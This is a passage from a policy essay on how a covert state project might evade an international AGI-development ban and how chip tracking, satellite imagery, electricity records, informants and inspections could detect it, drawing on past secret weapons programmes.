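A covert project could start from existing models. Scher and colleagues' proposal would let these keep running, and anyone can hold copies of open-weight models. A state could also steal weights before the ban began. Lohn (2026), in testimony to the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, lists model weights, algorithms, chips and unwritten training know-how among the things China may want to steal from American companies. Theft would be harder after the ban began, at least under Plan A. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* describes data centres with network connections so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades.

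If an AGI needs 100 times as much training as the best model at the start of the ban, starting from that model would save only 1 percent of the computation. But developers have learned to make finished models much better with comparatively short further training, especially on problems whose answers a computer can check. This is why the draft treaty limits such training to 10²³ FLOP. A project with 10,000 hidden H100s would exceed that limit in seven hours.

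An existing model could help a violator most by doing research. The later a ban starts, the better the surviving models will be at this, and once they are good enough, a government will no longer need to recruit those few hundred people.

### When AI does the research

Suppose a project has an AI that can do the work of an AI researcher. It runs many copies, and they find more efficient algorithms. The same chips can now run more copies, or more capable ones, which find further improvements. The project might then make years of progress in months without acquiring more chips.

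Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when total research doubles. With a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency also doubles the speed of research, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 21 percent less time than the last, and the loop speeds up. If r is 0.7, each takes 35 percent longer, and the loop fades. If r is 1, the doublings come at regular intervals.

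This simple model assumes that research needs only researchers, but it also needs experiments, which run on the same chips. If 30 percent of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments that AI cannot shorten, even infinitely fast researchers would make the work only 3.3 times faster. A hidden project would reach this limit sooner than a company with millions of chips, because chips running AI researchers can't run experiments at the same time. Better algorithms may also reduce the computing power that experiments need, but testing what happens at large scale still requires large experiments.

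The MIRI researcher who explained the draft treaty thought that AIs were not yet good enough to drive progress, but might soon be capable enough that inspectors would have to watch them as well as human researchers. AI could help a violator without doing all the work, but the work people still do would limit the gain. If that work takes up a quarter of a project's time, automating the rest makes the project at most four times as fast.

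Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. In Plan A, the deal begins about a year before AI can take over coding, and a member of the team has written that covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began after that point. MIRI's researcher also wants an agreement soon, partly because watching a few hundred people is easier than finding out what a widely copied model is doing.

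### How many AGI workers a hidden stock could run

A violator that built an AGI could run copies of it on the chips used to train it. The number of copies would be the chips' total computing power divided by the computing power each copy needs. Only the total is known, but the human brain offers a rough guide to what each copy might need. Joseph Carlsmith, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second a plausible range, and thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software.

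With chips again at 40 percent of their maximum speed, the numbers of AGIs working at human speed would be:

| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10¹³ FLOP/s each | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 400,000 | 4,000 | 40 |
| 100,000 | 4 million | 40,000 | 400 |
| 500,000 | 20 million | 200,000 | 2,000 |

Each AGI could run around the clock, doing the work of about four people on a 40-hour week. In the middle column, 100,000 chips would provide the equivalent of about 170,000 full-time experts, more than 30 times the technical staff of the leading AI companies. That would make a formidable research institute but add very little to the workforce of a large country. The project could also run fewer copies at higher speed.

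The table's range is too wide to support a confident claim in either direction. The first AGI might well be less efficient than a brain, and chips often run well below 40 percent of their maximum speed when they generate text instead of training. But a project whose AGIs improved their own software could move from the right of the table towards the left. The size of the initial workforce would then matter less than whether the AGIs could keep making these improvements with few chips.

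### More than a decade, or much less

Plan A estimates that a covert project would need more than ten years to reach a decisive lead. In the scenario's account of an open race, superintelligence arrives in 2031. Plan A stops the race in early 2030, yet the covert project in its China branch seems to match the best human experts only around 2043 and reach superintelligence around 2044. A reader in the discussion of *AI 2040* asked why one remaining year of work should take fourteen when every new algorithm is public and China can start from models almost as good as the best.

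One of the authors answered that compute drives progress and the covert project has very little of it. In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research before the deal, which is 200 times what the project has. This explains why the project is slower, but not why it is slower by this much. If progress were proportional to compute, one year's work would take 200 years. A delay of 14 years implies that the time needed grows roughly with the square root of the shortage (an exponent of 0.5), since √200 is about 14. If the exponent in the authors' model were 0.3, the delay would be five years, and at 0.7 it would be 41.

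This summary of a detailed model is crude, but it shows what the disagreement is about. Nobody has measured how much AI research slows down when researchers lose 99.5 percent of their chips, because no leading laboratory has tried it. The waiting-time formula gives a similar result. A 200-fold shortfall takes 13 years to close if algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year, and less than five if they improve threefold a year, as they have recently. Plan A's timetable is therefore plausible if regulators slow algorithmic progress, but much too long otherwise.

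A complete halt might not change the date. In the same discussion, a member of the Plan A team imagined a covert project with 100,000 chips under Plan S, the longer stop. By 2040, the project would have made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient and be a few years away from automating AI research, with superintelligence perhaps a few years after that. Its efficiency would grow by a factor of only 1.26 to 1.58 a year, more slowly than that of AI projects in the 2020s. But the rest of the world would have made no progress, so even an AGI might give the project an advantage that it would not have under Plan A.

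Other critics think all these calculations miss the main danger, a method far more efficient than any now in use. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects small experiments and published papers to lead to AGI. He thinks that once the right approach is public, tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence. The brain's efficiency is some evidence for this view. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 30 years. A machine that learned as efficiently could become an expert within the limit that Scher and colleagues set for a legal training run, and 100,000 H100s could train it in an afternoon.

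The comparison shows that such a method is physically possible, but not how soon anyone will find it. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain's way of learning, and AI researchers have been trying to improve their methods for decades. A commenter who sides with Plan A attributes about 90 percent of past algorithmic progress to improvements that depend on large amounts of compute. If so, a hidden team running small experiments would miss most of the improvements that matter. That is hard to reconcile with MIRI's finding about innovations that required little compute, unless ideas often take little compute to discover but are valuable only at scale, which may well be the case.

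New hardware could also change the calculation. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog claims that analogue computers, which use physical processes to do arithmetic, could be between a million and ten billion times as efficient as today's chips and could begin to spread between 2030 and 2035. He offers no evidence that anyone can build them at scale. A violator would also have to manufacture them in secret, unless they were already common. If they were, inspectors could no longer learn much by counting H100-equivalents.

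The scenario, in a passage quoted on the AI Futures Project's blog, gives the covert project less than a 10 percent chance of both staying undetected and moving fast enough. This estimate applies to one branch, with 500,000 chips and competent regulators. It already includes the chance of detection, so multiplying it by a separate detection estimate would count the same obstacle twice. Kokotajlo's group acknowledges that its members had differing intuitions about covert projects and that much more research would help.

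MIRI's researcher discusses a "shadow" project that governments could run to learn roughly how far a real covert project could have got. An international team would work under close supervision with as many chips as a violator might have hidden. The researcher is torn about the idea. It resembles hiring people to break into one's own computers, but a successful shadow project would have built what the ban exists to prevent.

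## How a hidden project could be found

A secret AGI project needs chips, electricity, cooling and skilled people, and any of these can reveal it. The other parties to a ban would look for them with their own satellites and intelligence services, and through whatever inspections the treaty allowed. Their chances of finding the project would depend mostly on its size.

### Three tasks

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides detection into three tasks. Inspectors have to track new chips from the factory to a monitored site, check that declared chips do only what the ban allows, and find undeclared chips. A failure in any one of these tasks is enough for a violator to escape detection.

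Tracking new chips is feasible because few companies can make them. Besides TSMC and ASML, inspectors could watch SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the only makers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 chip factories that matter. If tracking broke down, the parties could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten think no state could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because such plants are too large and complex. They expect this to remain true for some years.

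Checking declared chips is technically harder, but the inspectors know where the chips are. They can install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared computations to see whether the results match. Most of the more refined tools still need years of development, according to Scher and Thiergart, though physical access can often take their place. If doubts remain, the inspectors can insist that the operator switch the chips off.

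Inspectors can switch off only the chips they have found. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared sites to fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls, because smaller sites leave weaker traces and resemble more innocent buildings. This search has also received less attention than checking declared chips, and two of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare include no method of finding hidden sites. The search gets easier if tracking new chips works, because inspectors then have to find only chips that existed when the ban began.

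### Counting the chips

Inspectors could begin by comparing the number of chips that factories have made with the number that owners have declared. The difference is the number still missing. Epoch AI keeps a public ledger of this kind. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it covers 20.2 million frontier AI chips and attributes 15.7 million of them, or 78 percent, to specific companies, 1.12 million to China, and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown.

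Epoch AI estimates that five companies control about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, which makes most chips easy to attribute. The rest belong to dozens of smaller cloud companies, state-backed projects and unidentified buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A million chips is 5 percent of the total, over three times the share that Plan A expects inspectors to miss. Governments might be able to trace more chips because they could demand sales records, whereas Epoch AI relies on company disclosures, analysts' estimates and capital spending figures.

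Inspectors can know who owns the chips without knowing where they are. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and those it has located house only 15 percent of the chips. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that some data centres are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that many sites below 100 megawatts (MW) could together hold a significant amount of compute.

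Counts of AI chips are least certain in the countries where secrecy matters most. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* finds that estimates of China's stock vary widely, and it therefore urges Washington to require cloud companies to identify their customers. Even a modest error would be enough to hide a project. If a country owned 1.12 million chips and the count could be off by 10 percent either way, 112,000 chips could be missing without anyone noticing.

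Supply-chain records are still among the best evidence, because many of them are outside the violator's control. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists customs data and financial intelligence among the methods that require little or no access from the suspected state, though they do require cooperation from manufacturers, banks and exporting countries. In one American case from the early 2010s, a bank's report of suspicious activity exposed an international bribery scheme and led to several arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million. Data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the records of the companies that supply those components too.

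Chip records can help find a project of any size, but they are weakest for chips that a state makes at home without inspectors in its factories and for chips that changed hands before anyone kept careful records. Scher and Thiergart nevertheless think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for data centres. More than 80 percent of the electricity data centres used in 2024 went to work other than AI, so inspectors searching for data centres would visit many irrelevant buildings, including some that run a government's classified networks.

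### Satellite images

Chips turn electricity into heat, and much of the cooling equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it without the inspected state's permission. The table summarises Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of sites that nobody has tried to hide.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
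| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The largest of these sites stands out because its cooling equipment is unusually large for its building. The site needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, and only 3 percent of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment that looks normal for a medium-sized building. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container and uses a type of cooling unit found on 43 percent of US commercial buildings.

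Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that unconcealed sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents and much harder to detect below that. They cannot rule out that an actively hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 would go undetected, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The size matters because repeating Grok 4's training would take months with 100,000 H100-equivalents and years with 10,000.

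The 10 MW threshold rests on very little data. It comes from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many large sites the sample contained, and a perfect score is weak evidence if there were few. If the program found 10 sites out of 10, it could still miss up to 26 percent of such sites worldwide, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If it found 30 out of 30, the limit would be about 10 percent. The evidence about small sites is just as weak, since four misses in four attempts are compatible with a true detection rate of up to 53 percent.

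Finding a data centre somewhere in a large country is also harder than recognising one in a set of images. If a program wrongly flagged 1 percent of a million buildings, inspectors would have 10,000 false leads. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends ordinary satellite photographs mainly for sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and warns that analysts may not find even these unless they already know where to look. According to the report, automated searching is still mainly an idea.

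That report concerns public images in the visible and near-infrared range, and intelligence agencies may do better. Its two case studies show that such images are useful once analysts know where to look. In April 2025 the builder of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete, but a photograph from that month shows unfinished foundations. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs revealed 35 gas turbines where the company had been offered permits for 15. Construction is easier to follow than operation, because a finished building changes little from one image to the next. Thermal cameras might help with sites already in operation, and a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can record heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres.

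The threshold in H100-equivalents will rise as chips become more efficient, because detection by satellite depends on the heat that chips give off. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents drawing 237 MW, and projects 904,000 drawing 395 MW in 2028. At those rates, 10 MW would supply about 8,400 H100-equivalents today and 23,000 in 2028. The later a ban began, the more compute a violator could have in a site too small for satellites to identify reliably.

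### Electricity and signals

Electricity records can reveal a site that looks normal from above. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospitals also run continuously, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of over 10,000 MW. An electricity company can therefore see a steady 10 MW load but can't tell from the load alone that the customer is an AI project. A 1 MW load resembles that of a hotel or cold store, and at 0.1 MW there are millions of similar customers. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s use about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and think this is too little to be a useful clue.

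Outsiders also need the utility's cooperation, or a spy with access to its data. The government hiding the site may control the utility too. Electricity records are therefore most useful for checking suspicions raised by other evidence. Wasil and colleagues note that economists have used electricity figures this way to question China's reported growth.

Signals intelligence, the interception of communications, needs no permission, but it reveals a limited amount about training because the heavy traffic of a training run passes between chips inside the site. The traffic that leaves the building is modest and intermittent, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider it a weak signal that a careful violator could eliminate. They do not estimate the size at which interception fails. Interception may work better against the people running the project, who have to hire staff and order equipment. Sensors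 that detect vibration or noise have to be close to a site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but cannot be used to search a country.

### Informants and specialists

The risk of exposure by human sources depends on how many people know what the project is for, which can be a large number even if the building is small. If each of N insiders independently has a probability p of telling another government in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a thousand, that chance is 5 percent for 50 insiders, 39 percent for 500 and more than 99 percent for 5,000. This value of p is invented, and a violator would try to select people for whom it was lower, but the formula shows why a large staff endangers a secret project even if nearly everyone is loyal.

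Other states can try to raise p by offering money, anonymity and asylum. The usual model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's reward programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. In one case, three people who reported that Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' money shared $83 million. American law protected those informants, but someone inside a secret state project might risk prison or worse, and would need a safe way to reach the other side. For that reason, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes extending asylum to the informant's family.

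Scher's paper, published in June 2026, lists 28 ways to verify a ban on research, only eight of which are aimed at covert projects. He ranks these eight by an informal judgement of costs and benefits. Informants come first, followed by intelligence on known high-risk people and organisations, intelligence to identify unknown ones, interviews, and search warrants. The last three are public orders from leaders to comply, lie detection, and sting operations to catch researchers willing to join a secret project or chip owners willing to supply one. He includes lie detectors although he says scientists have not established that they work as a screening tool.

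Another 12 methods apply to declared organisations such as AI companies. They include resident auditors and AI systems that check code for forbidden research. Five concern what declared chips are doing, and the last three are meant to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher says five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. A few methods designed for declared chips would still hamper a covert project. For example, code checks would keep it from testing its discoveries on those chips.

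Specialists are easier to watch when there are few of them. The narrowest sensible count is the earlier estimate of about 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and including every software engineer would bring the total to tens of millions. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure. An intelligence service could follow much of a group that size, and would notice if several experts in one country left their jobs and stopped publishing at about the same time.

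The draft treaty would make this partly routine. It asks the parties to define the fields next to forbidden research and to build relationships with the people who work in them. States could then interview these researchers about their activities. The interviews need the host government's consent, but states can gather intelligence on hiring and travel without it. Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence service would probably notice a large project with many researchers and chips, but could miss a few people looking for a new approach on ordinary hardware. Developing many new ideas takes only a few chips, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s.

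He guesses that making the research illegal would cut total effort to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level. There would then be fewer people to monitor, but the estimate doesn't help much in predicting what scientists would do if their own government asked them to break the ban.

Human sources would also be much less useful if AI could do the research. A project that needs 20 people instead of 500 has fewer potential informants and recruits fewer specialists whose absence someone might notice. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially if a ban comes after AI can do the research.

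### How small chances add up

A source that would probably miss a project in any one year may still find it eventually. If the chance of detection is d each year, and each year is independent of the others, the probability that the project stays hidden for n years is

(1 − d)ⁿ.

Nobody has measured d for an AI project, so the table only shows what follows from different assumptions.

| Yearly chance of detection (d) | Hidden after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 14 years |
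|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 77% | 60% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 59% | 35% | 23% |
| 0.3 | 49% | 17% | 3% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The last column corresponds to the time the covert project in Plan A's China branch takes to reach superintelligence. A violator that needs 14 years will probably be caught even at d = 0.1, while one that needs two years has about an even chance of escaping detection at d = 0.3. The detection delay therefore has to be compared with the catch-up time, which is how long the project needs to reach the level at which the others have stopped. In the earlier example where the prize was nine times the penalty, deterrence required a 90 percent chance of discovery in time. For a project that takes 14 years, d must then be at least 0.15. For one that takes five years, it must be at least 0.37, or 0.44 if the other states need a year to respond.

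Several weak sources can together reach a value of about that size. If three independent sources each have a 10 percent chance of finding the project in a given year, the chance that at least one of them finds it is about 27 percent. Wasil and colleagues compare this to layers of Swiss cheese, in which each slice covers holes in the others.

Sources also corroborate one another. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is cheating, then sees evidence that is five times as likely if the rival is cheating as if it is not. It should raise its estimate to 21 percent. A second independent piece of equally strong evidence would raise the estimate to 57 percent, and a third to 87 percent. No single piece would be proof, but together they would make a strong case for an inspection.

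Both calculations assume independence, which fails in several ways. Some projects are better hidden than others. Suppose half of them have a yearly detection chance of 0.55 and the other half 0.05. The average is 0.3, but 40 percent of the projects will still be hidden after five years instead of 17 percent, and nearly all of those will be the well-hidden ones. Inspectors could then infer much less from another five years without a detection than the formula suggests.

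Several sources can also fail for the same reason. Satellite analysts, electricity experts and inspectors may all rely on the same list of suspect sites, in which case none of them will look for a project that isn't on it. Two agencies may trust the same informant. The chance of detection may also change over time. It could be highest at the start, when a violator is diverting chips and recruiting staff, and fall once the project is established, or it could grow as more people learn the secret. The history of secret weapons programmes is the best available evidence of how long states can keep such secrets.

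### Smaller and scattered sites

One argument against relying on detection is that a violation may need less and less compute. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a task that takes 100,000 H100s today would fit into a site near the limit of satellite detection in about two years. If they improved 1.5-fold a year, that would take about six years. A research ban that slowed algorithmic progress would therefore give inspectors more time before their methods failed.

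The draft treaty's threshold is 16 H100-equivalents, and the smallest site that satellites can reliably find is about 600 times that size. Nobody expects to enforce the threshold from space, so enforcement depends on owners declaring their chips, records of chip production and sales, and informants. At present levels of efficiency, a single undeclared cluster at the threshold would be far from an AGI project. The serious danger is that a state might have a great many of them.

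Developers already train some models across several data centres, and research on training over slower connections is advancing. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 sites of 5,000 each. They expect states to be willing to accept the resulting loss of efficiency, and think a state could probably hide each site if it had the chips.

In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a MIRI researcher acknowledges that the institute's draft treaty dealt with this threat inadequately. The treaty already banned such networks, but its registration rules were a poor way to find them. MIRI has now added a limit on the memory of unregistered clusters, which it calculates would nearly double the cost of a covert network and require five times as many sites. It thinks a network that large would be highly unlikely to stay secret, because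 technicians would visit each of its tens of thousands of sites and an inspection of any one might lead to the rest. MIRI is defending its own proposal, however, and its figures come from a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has tried.

Dividing a project among several sites makes each site harder to find but gives inspectors more sites to find. Suppose inspectors would have a 90 percent chance of finding one large site. If the project were split among 20 smaller sites, and finding any one would expose the rest, an 11 percent chance of finding each site would give inspectors about the same chance of exposing the whole project. But if finding one site did not lead inspectors to the others, the violator would lose only a twentieth of its chips.

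### States that refuse inspection

All of this assumes that governments will admit inspectors when the evidence points to a particular building. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand short-notice inspections that the inspected state may not refuse, but no member has ever done so. Koopmanschap and Barten don't analyze legal and political obstacles, but they acknowledge that these could stop verification before the technical limits do.

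*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over a ban on all nuclear tests in 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so someone would have to visit suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. They also disagreed about procedures and wording. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspection.

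Both numbers, three inspections a year and seven, were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither followed from the science. Each inspection was also an opportunity for espionage. Suppose that one of 100 suspicious sites is real and inspectors choose which to visit at random each year. Three visits a year would give them a 14 percent chance of finding it within five years, and seven would give them 30 percent. If other evidence narrowed the list to 20 sites, the chances would be 56 and 88 percent. Good intelligence could therefore do more for a ban than a few extra inspections.

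AI may be harder to inspect than missiles in fixed silos, which satellites can count. The same cluster of chips might serve a commercial product, a military programme and an intelligence agency, so an inspector looking for forbidden training could learn a lot about all three. Daley describes a vicious circle in which fear of espionage leads a state to restrict access, and the remaining uncertainty leads its rivals to demand more access, which makes the state more fearful. Better analysis can make this worse, because software that detects a violation can also extract secrets from innocent data. Daley wants inspection systems to separate evidence of compliance from everything else they might reveal, but considers this unproven against a hostile state.

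Daley is discussing an agreement that would require large training runs to be declared but would let development continue. A complete ban would give governments more reason to demand intrusive inspections, but it would impose an even greater burden on the states that must admit inspectors. If those states refused, their rivals could still use satellites, intercepted communications and informants, but none of these would reliably reveal a small, well-run project.

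Daley suggests starting to test verification methods before a treaty exists. An international group of scientists spent two decades working on ideas for monitoring nuclear tests that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He thinks AI will need the same kind of joint trials in much shorter cycles, and that governments, companies and independent scientists could begin them separately or unofficially.

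## How long past secret weapons programmes stayed hidden

There has never been an AGI ban, so nobody can measure how quickly other states would discover a secret violation. But states have secretly broken weapons treaties, and four cases are documented well enough to establish a timeline. They show how long a government can hide a violation, and how long its rivals may suspect one before they can prove or stop it.

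### Four violations

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop, make or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox weapons. American analysts doubted Soviet compliance from the mid-1970s. The first strong evidence came in April 1979, when a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores and at least 66 people died. When the United States raised the matter in March 1980, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, which some American scientists found plausible. The question stayed open until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain and described the programme. Britain and the United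 States protested privately, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered an end to it. Russia never opened its military biological laboratories, and the United States still accuses it of having an offensive programme.

Iraq had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) not to make nuclear weapons, and agreed to declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites. By 1982, after Israel had bombed one of its reactors, Iraq was secretly working on uranium enrichment, which concentrates the isotope needed for a bomb. Its main method used huge electromagnets, as the Manhattan Project had in the 1940s. Other countries had dropped the method as wasteful, and Western agencies were not looking for it, though by about 1989 they were worried about Iraqi purchases of centrifuge parts. IAEA inspectors regularly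 visited the research centre at Tuwaitha but saw only the buildings Iraq declared. After Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, the ceasefire terms gave inspectors much wider rights, and an Iraqi engineer told American officials about the magnets. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying the magnets away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the programme in July, and inspectors supervised the destruction of the equipment.

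Iran, also an NPT member, began work on centrifuges in 1985 and started building an enrichment plant at Natanz in about 2001. American officials had suspected a secret enrichment effort since the early 1990s. An Iranian exile group exposed the site in August 2002, and IAEA inspectors saw it the following February. Building the plant was not clearly a violation, because Iran's agreement at the time required it to declare a facility only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. But Iran had tested centrifuges elsewhere with undeclared uranium. It suspended enrichment in 2003 under a deal with three European governments. The United Nations imposed sanctions after Iran resumed enrichment in 2006.

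Iran built a second plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Western agencies watched it for several years before the American, British and French leaders revealed it in September 2009, more than two years before enrichment began there. A 2015 agreement stopped uranium enrichment at Fordow for a time, and the United States bombed both plants in June 2025.

Syria began building a reactor in its eastern desert in about 2001, with North Korean help, and did not declare it to the IAEA, although its agreement required it to. American analysts had noticed the building by 2006 but could not tell what it was. The builders had hidden the reactor's shape behind extra walls and a false roof, and had buried the cooling-water pipes. In early 2007 Israel obtained photographs taken inside the building. President Bush preferred diplomacy, partly because the CIA had found no other parts of a weapons programme.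 Israel bombed the reactor that September. An opinion piece published by the Jewish Policy Center calls the episode an American intelligence failure because the Israeli evidence surprised Washington.

### The detection delays

The detection delays in the table run from the start of each programme until another party had firm evidence of it. The dates of first suspicion are approximate.

| Programme | Start | First suspicion | Firm discovery | Delay in years | What settled the matter |
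|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1975 | Mid-1970s | 1989 | 14 | A scientist who fled |
| Iraqi enrichment | 1982 | 1989 | 1991 | 9 | Inspections after a lost war |
| Natanz | 1985 (centrifuge work) or 2001 (construction) | Early 1990s | 2003 | 18 or 2 | Exiles, then inspectors |
| Fordow | 2006 | 2007 | 2009 | 3 | Western intelligence |
| Syrian reactor | 2001 | 2006 | 2007 | 6 | Photographs from inside |

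The two figures for Natanz illustrate how hard it is to date nuclear programmes. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, warn that start and end dates are ambiguous and that researchers seldom test whether other dates would change their results. Fordow's start date is also disputed. Iran says it decided to build the plant in 2007, but satellite images suggest earlier work.

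With the longer figure for Natanz, the five programmes stayed hidden for a combined 50 years. Five discoveries in 50 years imply a yearly chance of detection of about 10 percent. With the shorter figure, the total is 34 years and the chance is about 15 percent. In the earlier example where the prize was nine times the penalty, deterrence required a yearly chance of detection of at least 15 percent for a 14-year project and 37 percent for a five-year one. On these figures, detection might just deter a slow AI project but would not deter a fast one. These estimates rest on only five cases, and even if all five were typical, the 95 percent interval around the 10 percent estimate would run from about 3 to 23 percent.

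If suspicion were enough to act on, the delays would be less than half as long overall and almost zero in the Soviet case. But suspicion can be wrong, as it was in 2003, when governments suspected Iraq of having secret weapons programmes.

The Soviet case suggests that insiders may expose secret programmes less often than the earlier calculation assumed. Biopreparat employed perhaps 30,000 people, most of whom did not know its full purpose. If 1,000 did, and one of them gave decisive evidence in 14 years, the yearly chance per insider was about one in 14,000, not the one in a thousand assumed earlier. At that rate, a project with 500 insiders would have a 3.5 percent chance of exposure each year instead of 39 percent. However, an open country would find it harder to keep so many people quiet than the Soviet Union did, because Soviet citizens could rarely travel.

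### What governments did with the proof

Israel destroyed Syria's reactor within about six months of obtaining the photographs. Inspectors could dismantle Iraq's equipment because Iraq had just lost a war. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads, and its accusers wanted Gorbachev's reforms to succeed, so proof led to private protests and a few site visits. A state with enough chips for its violation of an AI ban to matter would probably be a major power too.

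Iran was weaker, but its case still lasted decades. CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes sanctions, diplomatic offers and covert action after 2002, intended to persuade Iran's leaders that a bomb was not worth the consequences. According to the CIA's *Improving Role of Intel*, American policymakers concluded that they had no strong means of stopping North Korea, Israel, India or Pakistan once their weapons programmes were fully under way, by which point better intelligence would have made little difference.

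### How accurate intelligence estimates have been

The four cases are famous partly because intelligence services struggled with them, so they may make secret programmes look harder to detect than they usually are. Several researchers have studied larger samples, and their results seem at first to conflict.

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery examined American estimates of 16 countries, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s. Koch reports in *Weapons grade* that the United States had overestimated the nuclear capabilities of nine of them, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on 16 of the 25 states thought to have attempted a nuclear weapon, also found that overestimates were much more common than underestimates or correct estimates. It attributed the errors mainly to the influence of existing policy on analysts.

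Alex Bollfrass compared American, British and German archives and reported in Good Authority that American and British estimates were well over 90 percent correct, while continental European services were wrong half the time. He also found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s.

The results differ partly because the samples do. Montgomery judged countries, starting in the 1940s, while Bollfrass counted estimates. Bollfrass's tenfold ratio also leaves out the early years. An intelligence service that raised one false alarm about a country and then assessed it correctly 20 times could look bad in Montgomery's study and good in Bollfrass's. A service can also be right most of the time and still be poor at detecting secret programmes. If one country in 20 has a secret programme, an analyst who always reports none will be right 95 percent of the time.

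For a ban, the useful figure is how often an intelligence service says that a country is not cheating when it is. The *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*, which accompanies a study by Nicholas Miller, provides a similar figure for nuclear weapons. Miller scored 199 American judgements, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether particular countries were seeking nuclear weapons or would do so. About half of the judgements from 1957–58 were correct, as were 87 percent of those from 1960–66. In the later period, analysts judged 105 times that a country was not seeking the bomb or would not, and they were wrong 13 times, about once in eight. Over the whole decade, they put the chance at zero 36 times and were wrong three times. These judgements concerned intentions, mostly those of countries that had made no treaty promise to abstain, so they do not show how soon a service would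 discover a hidden plant.

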